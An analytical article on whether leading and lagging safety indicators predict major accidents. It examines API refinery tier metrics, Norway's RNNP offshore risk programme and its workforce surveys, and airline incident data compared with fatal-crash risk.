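The average refinery had 0.84 tier 1 events in 2025. At that year's rate, a site with 2,000 workers would average 1.15 a year, in line with the estimate CSB presented in 2012. API agrees that year-to-year changes are unreliable and prefers a five-year rolling average. It reports that, by this measure, the tier 1 rate has fallen by 33% since 2012 and the tier 2 rate by 34%, with a plateau in recent years.

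The 33% figure depends heavily on where the series starts. The "five-year" average for 2012 contains only two years, and one of them is 2011, which had the highest rate in the series and the fewest refineries reporting. The tier 1 average fell by 26% from the first full five-year period, 2011–2015, to 2021–2025, but by only 13% if the comparison starts from 2012–2016, which leaves out 2011. Chance alone would produce a fall of 13% about one time in 50, so the number of reported events probably did decline somewhat. *Health & Safety*, from AFPM, the refiners' and petrochemical makers' trade association, puts the improvement at half "over the last decade", but its figure also covers petrochemical plants. API's refinery series shows a halving only if the comparison starts in 2011.

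Changes in the definitions may account for part of the decline. The 2016 edition raised the tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, and tier 1 events dropped from 147 to 84 that year. The 2021 edition moved outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from tier 1 to tier 2 and removed spills of moderate ones from tier 2. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) warns that this may lower the counts without reducing the amount released. Refineries may well have had somewhat fewer serious releases per hour worked in the early 2020s than a decade before, but the data show no further improvement since about 2020.

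API told CSB in 2012 that it expected to publish results by company for 2014. Its summary for 2025 still gives only national totals.

### Do the lower tiers predict the upper ones?

Tier 3 and 4 measures could solve the problem of small numbers, because they count events that happen far more often. But each site sets its own definitions. Rafael Moure-Eraso, the CSB's chairman, told the agency's hearing that the Texas City refinery could count 23,000 near misses a year under one definition and a few hundred under another.

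Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical, vice-chair of the drafting committee, defended the lack of common definitions. One plant may rely on operators to correct problems, while another has many automatic safety systems. The second plant will record far more activations of those systems but isn't clearly less safe. This is a good argument against ranking different kinds of plants by a raw count. It is a weaker argument against common definitions for similar units, and CSB's Donald Holmstrom said some companies already compared leading indicators across their own plants.

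No published study seems to have shown whether tier 3 and 4 measures predict tier 1 and 2 events. Gomez said in 2012 that he knew of no rigorous published evidence that any one indicator was better than another, and he hoped companies would use their data to find out. Nobody can test this with national data, because API doesn't collect tier 3 and 4 measures in its annual survey.

*Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Forest, 2012), a conference paper from the chemical company Celanese, proposed comparing near misses and activations of shutdown systems and relief valves with later incidents. The abstract describes the statistical methods but gives no results. It also assumes that leading indicators are predictive "by definition", which is what a test should establish.

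The nearest evidence comes from staff surveys, which resemble tier 4 measures because they ask about topics like maintenance backlogs and repeated audit findings. Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared answers from over 7,700 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company with process safety events at those sites in the year before and the year after the survey. Some answers were related to events both before and after the survey, but several questions showed no relationship.

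A second study found no such predictive link. Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of a Middle Eastern oil and gas company, mostly in late 2018. Departments with better scores had slightly more process safety events in 2019 and 2020, but the correlations of 0.20 and 0.15 didn't differ reliably from zero. Better scores did correlate with more events in 2010, 2011 and 2013. Payne and colleagues suggest that managers had made improvements after those events. Alternatively, some departments may handle more hazardous equipment or have more staff, since the study didn't divide event counts by hours worked. With only 36 departments, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence either for or against surveys.

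API's national totals allow a crude comparison of the top two tiers of the pyramid. Between 2013 and 2015 the tier 2 rate fell by 16% while the tier 1 rate rose by 34%, so anyone who relied on tier 2 for a warning would have wrongly expected the tier 1 rate to fall. This is a single episode, picked out after the fact, and is weak evidence about what happens inside one refinery.

At the hearing, Gomez sensibly distinguished statistics from individual warnings. Some plants use gaskets that change colour when hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, leaks through them. An engineer who sees one change colour should fix the leak without waiting for a study. The missing evidence matters when a company or an auditor counts such events and takes a drop in the count to mean that risk has fallen.

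### The Board closes its recommendation

In October 2022 CSB closed its recommendation to API as an "acceptable alternative action", for reasons given in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). The Board acknowledged that the committee still had no community leaders, regulators, environmental groups or scientific experts, but noted that API had invited wide participation and that membership was voluntary. It was satisfied that the standard provided leading and lagging indicators for national reporting, and it praised additions such as the severity weights.

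When the Board gave its reasons, it didn't mention statistical power or the lack of common definitions in tiers 3 and 4, two of its main criticisms ten years earlier. API had fixed neither problem. The 2021 edition had made the numbers at each site even smaller by removing some spills from tier 1. The Board also gave credit for national reporting of leading indicators, which was generous because companies report only the two lagging tiers nationally.

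API published a fourth edition of the standard on 6 August 2026, which adjusts cost thresholds for inflation and improves the assessment of how hazardous a release is when it doesn't ignite (API, 2026). Tier 3 and 4 indicators remain internal, on the grounds that they are unique to each facility. An outside auditor must ask each refinery for them, and can use them only to compare that refinery with its own past.

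## Norway's annual measurement of offshore accident risk

Every spring Norway's offshore safety regulator publishes figures on how close the country's oil and gas platforms came to a major accident in the previous year. The programme, RNNP (from the Norwegian for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activities"), has data going back to 1996. It counts precursor events and weights each by the deaths it could have caused. It also collects equipment test results and surveys the offshore workforce. Because RNNP collects all of these, researchers have been able to test whether survey answers predict leaks, which nobody can do with the American refiners' national totals.

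### A dispute about safety

RNNP, Norway's annual measurement of offshore accident risk, grew out of a dispute in the late 1990s. Unions and government officials claimed that offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while company managers claimed it had never been better. Vinnem (2025), who developed RNNP's method, describes the dispute in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, a 25th-anniversary review of the programme. Major accidents killed more than 170 people in the Norwegian offshore industry between 1970 and 1985, including 123 in the Alexander Kielland accident of 1980, but by the late 1990s they were too rare to show which side was right.

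Havtil (2026), the regulator, records no major accident on a platform since 1990, with a major accident defined as one in which at least three to five people may be exposed. By the rule of three, 35 years without one are compatible with a rate of up to 0.086 major accidents a year across the whole industry, or about one every 12 years.

The project began under the Safety Forum, a body of unions, employers and authorities that still approves each report. According to Vinnem, the parties quickly accepted the first results, published in 2001, as objective facts, although they showed a risk that was far from low. The unions' role in overseeing the work probably helped the results gain acceptance, and the American refinery union had no such role.

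### The events that count

Havtil collects data on what it calls defined situations of hazard and accident. Ten of these could lead to a major accident on a platform. They are unignited leaks of oil or gas, ignited leaks, loss of well control, other fires, passing ships on a collision course, drifting objects, collisions with vessels working at the field, damage to the platform's structure or anchoring, leaks from pipelines and risers (the pipes that carry oil and gas up from the seabed), and damage to pipelines and risers.

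Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, the programme's methods guide, explains the reasoning behind the full list of events, which also includes helicopter incidents. Havtil wanted every known route to a fatal accident, apart from ordinary work accidents, to include at least one of the events. It also wanted events that people could observe and record reliably.

Each kind of incident has its own threshold for being counted. A leak from the processing equipment counts if it releases at least 0.1 kilograms a second. Vinnem thinks the programme may need to reconsider its assumption that smaller leaks can't cause a major accident. A passing ship counts if it is heading into the safety zone around a platform and nobody has contacted it at least 25 minutes before it could hit the platform.

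Havtil excludes helicopter incidents from its total indicator. A panel of pilots, technicians and company safety staff reviews the most serious ones and judges how many barriers remained to prevent a fatal accident. The total indicator is therefore an incomplete measure of how dangerous offshore work is, because helicopters account for a large share of the workers' risk. Fatal helicopter crashes occurred in 1997 and 2016, during the period in which no platform had a major accident.

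The counts also depend on how hard an organisation looks for events. Havtil checks what operators send against its own databases. In 2025 it counted 208 injuries offshore, but it had received no official injury form for 60% of them, including 12 of the 23 serious injuries. Without its quality checks, it would have missed these cases.

### From events to expected deaths

The total indicator estimates how many people the year's precursor events would have killed on average, given how such events tend to develop. If N is the number of events of one kind on one type of platform, and w is the expected number of deaths from each, then

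R = Σ (N × w)

where the sum runs over all ten kinds of event and all types of platform. Havtil divides R by the hours worked and rescales the result so that 2005 equals 100.

For a well incident, w is the chance of a blowout multiplied by the expected number of deaths from one. The chance of a blowout is a conditional probability weight, meaning the chance that a precursor event would have ended in disaster. Havtil puts it at 0.002 for the mildest category, where the crew regains control by a standard procedure. A blowout on a fixed platform would kill 0.75 people on average, so w = 0.002 × 0.75 = 0.0015. For a serious escape of shallow gas, which comes from a pocket not far below the seabed, the chance of a blowout is 0.75, so w = 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

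For leaks, Havtil started from companies' risk analyses of their own platforms. For each platform and leak size, it divided the predicted number of deaths by the predicted number of leaks, then averaged the results across platforms. This gave 0.0022 deaths for a small leak, 0.0139 for a medium one and 0.121 for one above 10 kilograms a second. To avoid sudden jumps between sizes, Havtil draws straight lines between these values. A leak of x kilograms a second, up to 5.5, has a weight of 0.0023x + 0.0009, so a leak of 0.5 kilograms a second has a weight of 0.00205.

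The table applies these weights to three of the counts for 2025. For simplicity, it assumes that every event happened on a fixed platform and that every leak released 0.5 kilograms a second. The last row adds a hypothetical shallow gas incident for comparison.

| Event | Number | Weight | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 5 | 0.00205 | 0.010 |
| Well incident, mildest category | 14 | 0.0015 | 0.021 |
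| Structural damage, ordinary grade | 6 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Serious shallow gas incident | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The 25 real events add up to 0.127 expected deaths, less than a quarter of what the single shallow gas incident would contribute. The total indicator can therefore rise sharply in a year when the number of events falls. Havtil smooths the indicator with a three-year average and advises readers to follow the trend.

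This is a large improvement on the Baker panel's index, which took little account of severity. But the weights are much less certain than they look. Havtil took most of them from 23 risk analyses carried out between 2010 and 2019, whose estimates vary widely. For a collision with a supply ship or similar vessel, the expected deaths range from 0.001 on one installation to 24.9 on another. Havtil suspected that some analysts had underestimated the strength of platforms, because a detailed calculation showed that one steel platform could absorb four times the impact its analysts had assumed. Havtil used the median, 0.36, for the worst grade of collision and chose lower figures for milder ones.

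Other weights are based on judgement. Havtil's own drilling specialists estimated the chances of a blowout. Most risk analyses were no use for structural damage, so Havtil worked from accidents worldwide and assumed that the number of minor incidents is related to the number of serious ones. This is the assumption behind the accident triangle, applied here within one group of hazards. In the worked example, structural damage accounts for three-quarters of the expected deaths from the real events.

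Errors in the weights distort the indicator's trend less than its level, because the same weights apply in every year. When Havtil revised the weights in 2020, it recalculated the series back to 2000. Errors could still distort the trend if the mix of events changed, for example if leaks became rarer while structural damage didn't.

### Barrier tests and maintenance

A fixed weight also assumes that a platform's remaining barriers are as good as they were in the risk analyses. If the gas detectors deteriorate, every leak becomes more dangerous but adds the same amount to the indicator. To follow the barriers themselves, Havtil has collected the results of routine equipment tests since 2002. These are Hopkins's type B, failures found by testing. Some of the results for 2025 were:

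| Equipment | Platforms testing | Average tests per platform | Average failure rate | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves (closing) | 70 | 12 | 1.3% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves, which release gas pressure | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Deluge valves, which supply water to put out fires | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% |
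| Safety valves down the well | 85 | 86 | 1.9% | 2% |

Average failure rates work well for the industry as a whole, but a single platform's average is useful only if it runs enough tests. A platform that tests its riser valves 12 times and finds one failure has a rate of 8%, far above the norm. If all 70 platforms ran 12 tests and their valves truly failed 1% of the time, each platform would have a 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%, chance of at least one failure, and about eight would exceed the norm by luck. Six exceeded it in 2025, and their valves may be no worse than those on other platforms. A high failure rate across 452 fire detector tests a year is much harder to attribute to chance.

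The programme has also covered maintenance since 2009. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015, and it grew on 40 of the 77 platforms that reported hours. But the backlog on safety-critical equipment fell somewhat, so the total exaggerates the danger. An hour of overdue painting adds as much to the total as an hour of overdue valve repair, which is a common weakness of measures that count activity.

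### The results for 2025 and the long trend

Operators had 34 near misses in 2025 that could have led to major accidents, according to Havtil's press release. (Its summary report gives 32, possibly because it leaves out two leaks from underwater equipment far from any manned platform.) Five were oil or gas leaks, the same number as in 2024 and all in the smallest category. There were also 15 well incidents, 14 of them in the mildest category.

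The remaining well incident was serious. During a cutting operation on the Deepsea Bollsta drilling rig, water mixed with gas shot up through the drill floor, and gas spread quickly to several parts of the rig. Havtil weights such events case by case, and here it took account of the limited volume that escaped. The total indicator fell slightly from 2024, partly because hours worked, which it is divided by, rose by 8%. If Havtil had given this incident a higher weight, the indicator could have risen instead.

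The long-term trend is better supported. Near misses peaked at 120 in 2002 and fell to below 40 by 2013. Leaks fell from around 40 a year just after 2000 to six in 2012. The total indicator fell even further than the raw count, so the decline wasn't limited to trivial events. The drop in leaks is far too large to be due to chance, and Havtil's checks on reporting make it unlikely that operators stopped recording them.

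Since 2013 there has been little change. In 2023 the number of near misses dropped to 26, and Vinnem wondered whether the fall would last, but the count was back above 30 the following year. Havtil would also struggle to detect a moderate deterioration. It compares each year with a range that should contain 90% of results if nothing has changed. In its example, an event that has averaged six a year must reach 12 before the rise counts as significant. Leaks could therefore nearly double before this test found a significant rise. This is the same problem of statistical power that the refiners have, but on a national scale.

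Vinnem points out that the barrier tests and the workforce survey also stopped improving around 2013. These are separate measures, so a real stall in progress is more likely than a floor in the event counts. Vinnem suspects that the collapse in oil prices at about that time caused the stall, but acknowledges that nobody has established the connection. The consultancy Safetec concluded in 2023 that suppliers' worse contract terms after the collapse would increase the risk of major accidents, but the total indicator hasn't risen. Either Safetec was wrong, or the pressure on suppliers has weakened safety in ways that the precursor counts don't measure. Without major accidents, there is no direct way to tell which.

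### What needs renewal

In the anniversary review, Vinnem calls the programme a success for most of its history but says it needs revitalising. Trust between unions and companies has declined again, and operators increasingly think that "good enough is good enough", though Norwegian rules require continuous improvement. Vinnem wants to keep the data collection unchanged but change how Havtil presents the data.

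Vinnem's main proposal is a broader overall indicator that would combine major hazards with work accidents, barrier tests, working conditions and the survey. Havtil could then publish a figure for each large or medium-sized company, which it can't do with near misses because there are too few. Even the companies' leak rates currently appear only anonymously.

The broader indicator seems like a mistake. It would be more stable at company level because it would contain more data, but most of the added data would not concern major accidents. As at Texas City, a company could improve its score by reducing back sprains while its leaks increased. Vinnem acknowledges that the result would depend on the weights and be harder to explain. Vinnem also considers publishing barrier test results by company, which would be more useful because the tests are numerous and concern major accident hazards.

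### Does the survey predict leaks?

Havtil has surveyed the workforce every other year since 2001. The questionnaire includes 39 statements about safety climate, which is roughly how seriously employees think their workplace takes safety. Workers also report how often they fear each of 14 kinds of accident. One statement concerns pressure not to report incidents that could "mess up the statistics", and the answers to it improved in 2025. More than 40% of workers still thought that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

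In 2025, 6,349 people answered the questionnaire, about a quarter of Havtil's estimate of the workforce. Response rates have ranged from 20% to 55%, and Vinnem says they have gradually fallen as the questionnaire has grown longer. Vinnem also suspects that few temporary workers reply. That is a serious gap if temporary workers do some of the most dangerous jobs or are the most afraid to complain.

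Several early attempts to relate the survey to leaks were inconclusive. Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010) then carried out the most extensive study up to that time, *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*. They used linear regression on leak data from 1996 to 2009, together with barrier tests and survey answers, and found significant correlations between the number of leaks and the safety-climate indicators.

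A positive result after several failures deserves some caution. Havtil notes that the survey's many questions allow an almost endless number of analyses. If a researcher tested each of the 39 climate statements separately at the usual 5% level, about two would correlate with leaks by chance.

A year later, *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik et al., 2011) provided more specific evidence from a single oil and gas company. It compared the survey answers of 2,188 employees with the leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks in the following 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

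But installations with worse scores also had more leaks in the 12 months *before* the survey. There are at least three possible explanations. A poor climate may cause leaks, through skipped checks and unreported faults. Leaks may worsen the scores, because people who have just had a gas alarm give gloomier answers. Or some installations may be old and hard to run, which causes both leaks and complaints year after year. In the third case, the survey would still predict leaks, but last year's leak count might predict them just as well, and improving the climate wouldn't stop them.

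Kongsvik and colleagues concluded that the score could serve as both a leading and a lagging indicator. Payne's 2010 study had supported the same conclusion, but the 2023 study did not. Overall, the evidence favours a real but modest relationship between safety climate and leaks. None of these studies shows a relationship with major accidents, which were too rare to study.

*Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined, from a platform manager's perspective, survey data from before three serious close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored worse than the industry average a year earlier. Each installation's scores had changed so little over time that the researchers doubted managers would have acted on the changes. They called their results inconclusive.

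### Why a valid survey can miss the next accident

These findings are compatible. Suppose 20 of an industry's 100 platforms get bad survey scores, and each of those 20 has a 4% chance of a serious close call in the next year, double the 2% chance for each of the other 80. On average, the platforms with bad scores would have 0.8 close calls a year and the rest would have 1.6.

The survey in this example is valid across the industry, and a study with enough platforms and a common enough outcome, such as leaks, would detect that. Yet two-thirds of the close calls happen on platforms with acceptable scores, because there are more of them. A platform with a bad score has a 96% chance of having no close calls during the year. If researchers picked three close calls at random, there would be a 74% chance that at most one came from a platform with a bad score. So Kvalheim and colleagues' result is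 what one should expect even from a valid survey.

The manager of one platform needs to know whether it is becoming more dangerous, but a comparison of 28 installations mostly shows how they differ from one another. Those differences may come from age or design, which hardly change, so a score that reflects them could stay the same while the platform becomes more dangerous. Small samples also make the scores noisy. If 25 people on a platform rate a statement from one to five and their answers have a standard deviation of one point, the average has a standard error of 0.2. The manager could not tell a real decline of that size from a change in who filled in the form.

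A platform's average can also hide concerns among the drillers, whose work is where a blowout would start. If they have lost confidence in their equipment but the much larger group of maintenance and catering staff haven't, the average barely changes. The survey takes place every second year, so the latest answers may be almost two years old.

An auditor with time to visit only 20 of the 100 imaginary platforms should still choose the ones with bad scores. Those 20 would have a third of the close calls, while 20 picked at random would have a fifth on average. It would be wrong to tell the operators of the other 80 that their scores show their platforms are safe, because those platforms would have the remaining two thirds of the close calls.

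## Airline incidents and the risk of fatal crashes

In the early 1990s, the major US airlines with more incidents and nonfatal accidents tended to have slightly fewer passenger deaths. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this by comparing airlines' lesser events with their fatal crashes, and published it with Alexander Wang in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Taken at face value, the result means that an auditor who sent inspectors to the airlines with the most incidents would have sent them to the safer airlines. Nobody could make the same comparison for Norway's platforms, because they had no major accidents.

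### Barnett's correlations

In May 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, compared airlines on their accidents and incidents without separating out the fatal ones. Including nonfatal events is appealing because, like leaks at refineries, they are more common than disasters and provide more data. Barnett tested whether these combined counts measure the risk of fatal crashes.

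His measure of danger was death risk per flight, the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it:

Q = V ÷ N

where N is the number of flights and V adds up the share of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to V, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. From 1987 to 1996 the big national airlines flew 44.7 million domestic flights and had 15 fatal accidents, with a V of 6.63, so Q was about 1 in 6.7 million.

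Barnett correlated each major airline's Q with its rate of lesser events from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall perfectly together, −1 means one rises as the other falls, and 0 means no such relationship. An "accident" here involves serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and "serious" accidents exclude turbulence, mishaps at the gate and other minor cases.

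| Nonfatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four are negative. Barnett (1997) pointed out in *Up Where We Belong*, the slides for a talk, that removing minor events from the count made it worse, although this ought to have improved it.

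Incident and accident rates didn't track death risk over time either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, incidents and accidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while death risk fell by a factor of three. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) later found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per departure and death risk across the 20 years from 1987 to 2006. Barnett and Wang concluded that safety staff should learn what they can from every incident, but that incident data don't help to measure how safe an airline is now.

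### Too few crashes to tell

An FAA study, *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, reprinted the correlations but soundly warned against taking them literally. The same study ranks eight major airlines by death risk. If Barnett's correlations also came from about eight airlines, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.84 to +0.48, which includes moderately strong positive correlations.

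When airlines' incident counts are compared with their death risk, death risk is the noisy measure. Suppose one airline would average two fatal crashes over the period and a safer airline would average one. The safer airline still has a 39% chance of having at least as many crashes as the more dangerous one. Even an incident count that measured the true risk perfectly would therefore often disagree with the crash record.

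The FAA study's rankings show the same instability. They cover three overlapping ten-year periods between 1974 and 1993. A different airline came first in each period, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two.

Barnett and Wang made this argument themselves in defence of USAir, which accounted for more than half of the big airlines' V in 1987–1996 but only a fifth of their flights. They calculated that if all the airlines were equally safe, the unluckiest would do at least that badly about one time in nine. USAir's death risk was five times that of its competitors in that decade, but had been about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. There were too few crashes to show that USAir was dangerous, and for the same reason too few to show that incident counts are useless. Barnett and Wang were right that nobody had validated the counts, but they went too far in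 treating the missing correlation as a reason to dismiss them.

Chance is a poor explanation for the long-term trend. According to the FAA study, the risk of death per flight on US domestic jets fell from one in two million in 1967–1976 to one in seven million in 1977–1986. The count of lesser events doubled while the risk of death fell that far, so it was no guide to the trend in deaths.

### The same comparison in 2025

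The accident rate and the risk of death moved in opposite directions again in 2025. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) reported that the worldwide accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. Its "fatality risk", which works like Barnett's Q but includes crew, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million. Over 38.7 million flights, the 2025 figure is equivalent to between six and seven crashes with no survivors, up from about two the year before. If the risk had been the same in both years, a split as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18% of the time.

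ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, also recorded fewer accidents on scheduled flights in 2025 (85, down from 95) and more deaths (387, up from 296). Its count of fatal accidents fell from ten to four, while IATA's, which covers a different set of flights, rose from seven to eight. The trend is clearer over a longer period, with IATA's rate falling from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

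IATA also publishes both measures for eight regions, which allows a rough repeat of Barnett's test.

| Region of airline | Accident rate 2024 | Fatality risk 2024 | Accident rate 2025 | Fatality risk 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12.13 | 0 | 7.86 | 2.19 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.08 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 1.44 | 0 | 2.74 | 0.69 |
| Europe | 1.48 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 0 |
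| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.84 | 0.37 | 1.77 | 0.26 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| North America | 1.49 | 0 | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| North Asia | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Across the eight regions, the correlation between accident rate and fatality risk was −0.15 in 2024 and +0.99 in 2025. Most of the change comes from Africa, whose airlines had 11 accidents with no deaths on board in 2024 and seven accidents, some of them fatal, in 2025. Taken alone, the 2024 figures would support Barnett's view, and the 2025 figures would suggest that accident counts are a nearly perfect indicator. Neither year had enough fatal crashes to settle whether accident rates predict fatality risk.

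The same caution applies to IATA's safety audit. Airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may make airlines safer, but well-run airlines may also be more likely to join, or registered airlines may fly to better airports. Barnett and Wang found evidence that where airlines fly affects their risk. On routes between rich and developing countries, airlines from both groups of countries had a death risk of about 1 in 600,000 per flight, although airlines from rich countries were far safer at home.

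### Reporting, survival and different hazards

If the negative correlations were not due to chance, one cause could be that careful airlines report a larger share of their incidents. The number of incidents an airline counts depends on how hard it looks for them as well as on how many happen. Suppose a careful airline has 100 incidents per 100,000 flights and its staff report 80 of them. A careless airline has 150, but its staff fear punishment and report only 60. The careless airline has 50% more incidents, but its published rate is 25% lower.

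Reporting bias should be strongest for minor events, which are easy to leave out of the records, and weakest for serious accidents, such as a wrecked undercarriage. But Barnett's correlation is most negative for serious accidents. The differences among his four correlations could easily be due to chance, so this pattern neither supports nor rules out reporting bias.

Definitions also affect the counts. IATA counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It hasn't adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies, and the accident rate understates how much safety has improved.

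Differences in how often airlines save everyone aboard fit the pattern in Barnett's table better than differences in reporting do. A serious nonfatal accident is by definition one that everybody survived. Suppose two airlines each have ten emergencies that could kill people. The first saves everyone aboard in nine of them, and the second in six. Because the first keeps more emergencies from becoming fatal, it will record nine serious nonfatal accidents and one fatal accident, while the second will record six and four.

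Barnett gives the example of an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel at cruising altitude in 1983. Its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba, and nobody died. He says many people found this more reassuring than horrifying. The landing reflected well on the pilots, but several barriers had already failed when the plane ran out of fuel, and another crew might not have had an airstrip within reach. A single accident can be evidence that one barrier is strong and another is weak, but a count of accidents doesn't show which barriers held and which failed.

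Minor and fatal accidents also tend to come from different hazards, the same problem as with the accident triangle. According to IATA, the most common accidents in 2025 included landing gear failures, damage on the ground and tail strikes, in which the tail scrapes the runway. Loss of control in flight is a leading cause of deaths, but IATA recorded no such accident that year. An airline could halve its tail strikes without making a loss of control less likely.

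Chance is enough to explain the differences between airlines, and the other explanations are plausible but untested. The long-term trend is probably mostly due to deadly crashes and minor damage coming from different hazards, since the industry could then make deadly crashes much rarer while minor damage became more common.

### Weighting the near misses

In a later set of slides, *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett proposed weighting each event, including lesser ones, by the average number of deaths that similar events have caused. He took the idea from the Oakland Athletics baseball team's method for rating players. Norway's regulator weights its precursor events in much the same way, but it took most of its weights from risk analyses, while Barnett used past outcomes.

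A runway incursion is the presence on a runway of an aircraft, vehicle or person that shouldn't be there. Suppose that 2% of the most severe incursions end in a collision that kills airline passengers, and that such a collision kills half the passengers on one airliner. Each of these incursions then has a weight of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A year with seven of them and no deaths scores 0.07, as if one crash had killed 7% of the people on board, so Barnett would call it a lucky year.

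The weights are harder to choose. Between 1994 and 2007, US airports had 199 incursions in category A (the most severe), 297 in category B and 1,152 in category C. Three were fatal, and one of those killed every passenger on a commercial plane. Barnett listed three ways to allocate the risk: assigning it all to category A, spreading it equally over all 1,648 incursions, or spreading it over all of them with the most weight on A and the least on C.

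Two invented years illustrate how much the choice matters. The first has 20 incursions in category A, 20 in B and 60 in C. The second has 10, 25 and 120. For the graded option, the example assumes that an A incursion is ten times as dangerous as a C, and a B three times. The weighted total for 1994–2007 is then 10 × 199 + 3 × 297 + 1,152 = 4,033, so a C incursion has a 3 ÷ 4,033, or 0.07%, chance of being fatal.

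| Allocation | Chance that an A, B or C incursion is fatal | Expected fatal incursions, first year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 1.5%, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −50% |
| Equal | 0.18% each | 0.18 | 0.28 | +55% |
| Graded 10:3:1 | 0.74%, 0.22%, 0.07% | 0.24 | 0.22 | −8% |

Depending on how risk is allocated among the categories of incursion, the same events imply that runway risk has halved, risen by half or hardly changed. (Multiplying by the share of passengers killed, as Barnett does, would alter the totals but not the percentage changes.) Three fatal incursions are too few to show which allocation is right. Even if all the risk is assigned to category A, the chance that a category A incursion is fatal could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.4%, because a long-run average of anything from 0.6 to 8.8 fatal incursions could plausibly have produced three.

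The risk of midair collisions was harder to estimate because scheduled US airliners had none between 1994 and 2008. They did have 65 near-collisions that the FAA classed as critical and 372 that it classed as potentially dangerous. Barnett thought an estimate of zero risk was artificial and questioned whether anyone seriously believed it. By the rule of three, the chance that a critical near-collision becomes a collision could be anything up to 3/65, or 4.6%, and choosing a figure within that range is a matter of judgement.

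Barnett and three MIT undergraduates sorted about 5,000 US incidents and accidents from 1994 to 2008 into groups and calculated an adjusted death risk. Barnett said that this required judgement calls, none of which was self-evidently correct.

| Year | Actual death risk per flight | Adjusted death risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 1999 | 1 in 129 million | 1 in 5.8 million |
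| 2003 | 1 in 9.3 million | 1 in 10.2 million |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 in 14.8 million |

Measured by actual deaths, 1999 was about 20 times safer than 1995, but the adjusted figures make it slightly more dangerous. The adjusted comparison is easier to believe for two years so close together. The adjusted series is a more sensible summary than a raw count of incidents or one year's deaths, but its smoothness doesn't prove that it's valid, since any average over thousands of events will be smooth. A proper test would check whether the adjusted risk in one period predicts deaths in the next.

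An earlier forecast shows how hard such a test is to interpret. In 2000, Barnett and Paull used runway collisions, especially dangerous incursions and other data to predict 15 fatal runway accidents at US airports with control towers over 2003–2022. The expected toll was 700–800 deaths (INFORMS, *Risk of 700-800 Deaths in US Airport Runway Collisions*, 2000). Nothing close to that happened. Barnett later counted only three fatal incursions in 1994–2007, and Good Morning America reported in 2023 that the country's last fatal airline crash had been in 2009. However, the forecast assumed no improvement in safety, and Barnett (2001) was urging new technology and training to prevent the collisions. The absence of the predicted crashes could mean either that the precautions worked or that the forecast gave the incursions too much weight.

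One part of that work is sounder. Barnett tested how the risk of dangerous incursions varied with N, the number of take-offs and landings at an airport. The data fitted a rule in which risk grows with N², but not rules based on N or N³. This makes sense, because the number of pairs of aircraft that could collide grows roughly with the square of the traffic. Under the N² rule, an airport with 500,000 take-offs and landings a year would have four times the risk of one with 250,000. The near misses helped to show where the danger was, and using them this way doesn't require knowing how many end in a crash.

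### Reading incidents for their causes

Airlines and regulators mostly use incident data to learn what goes wrong, rather than for scoring. In confidential reporting, pilots, controllers and mechanics describe their own mistakes to people who remove the names before passing on the lessons. In the United States, NASA runs such a system so that reports don't go straight to the FAA, which can punish pilots. In flight-data monitoring, airlines check recordings from routine flights for events such as approaches that were too fast or too steep.

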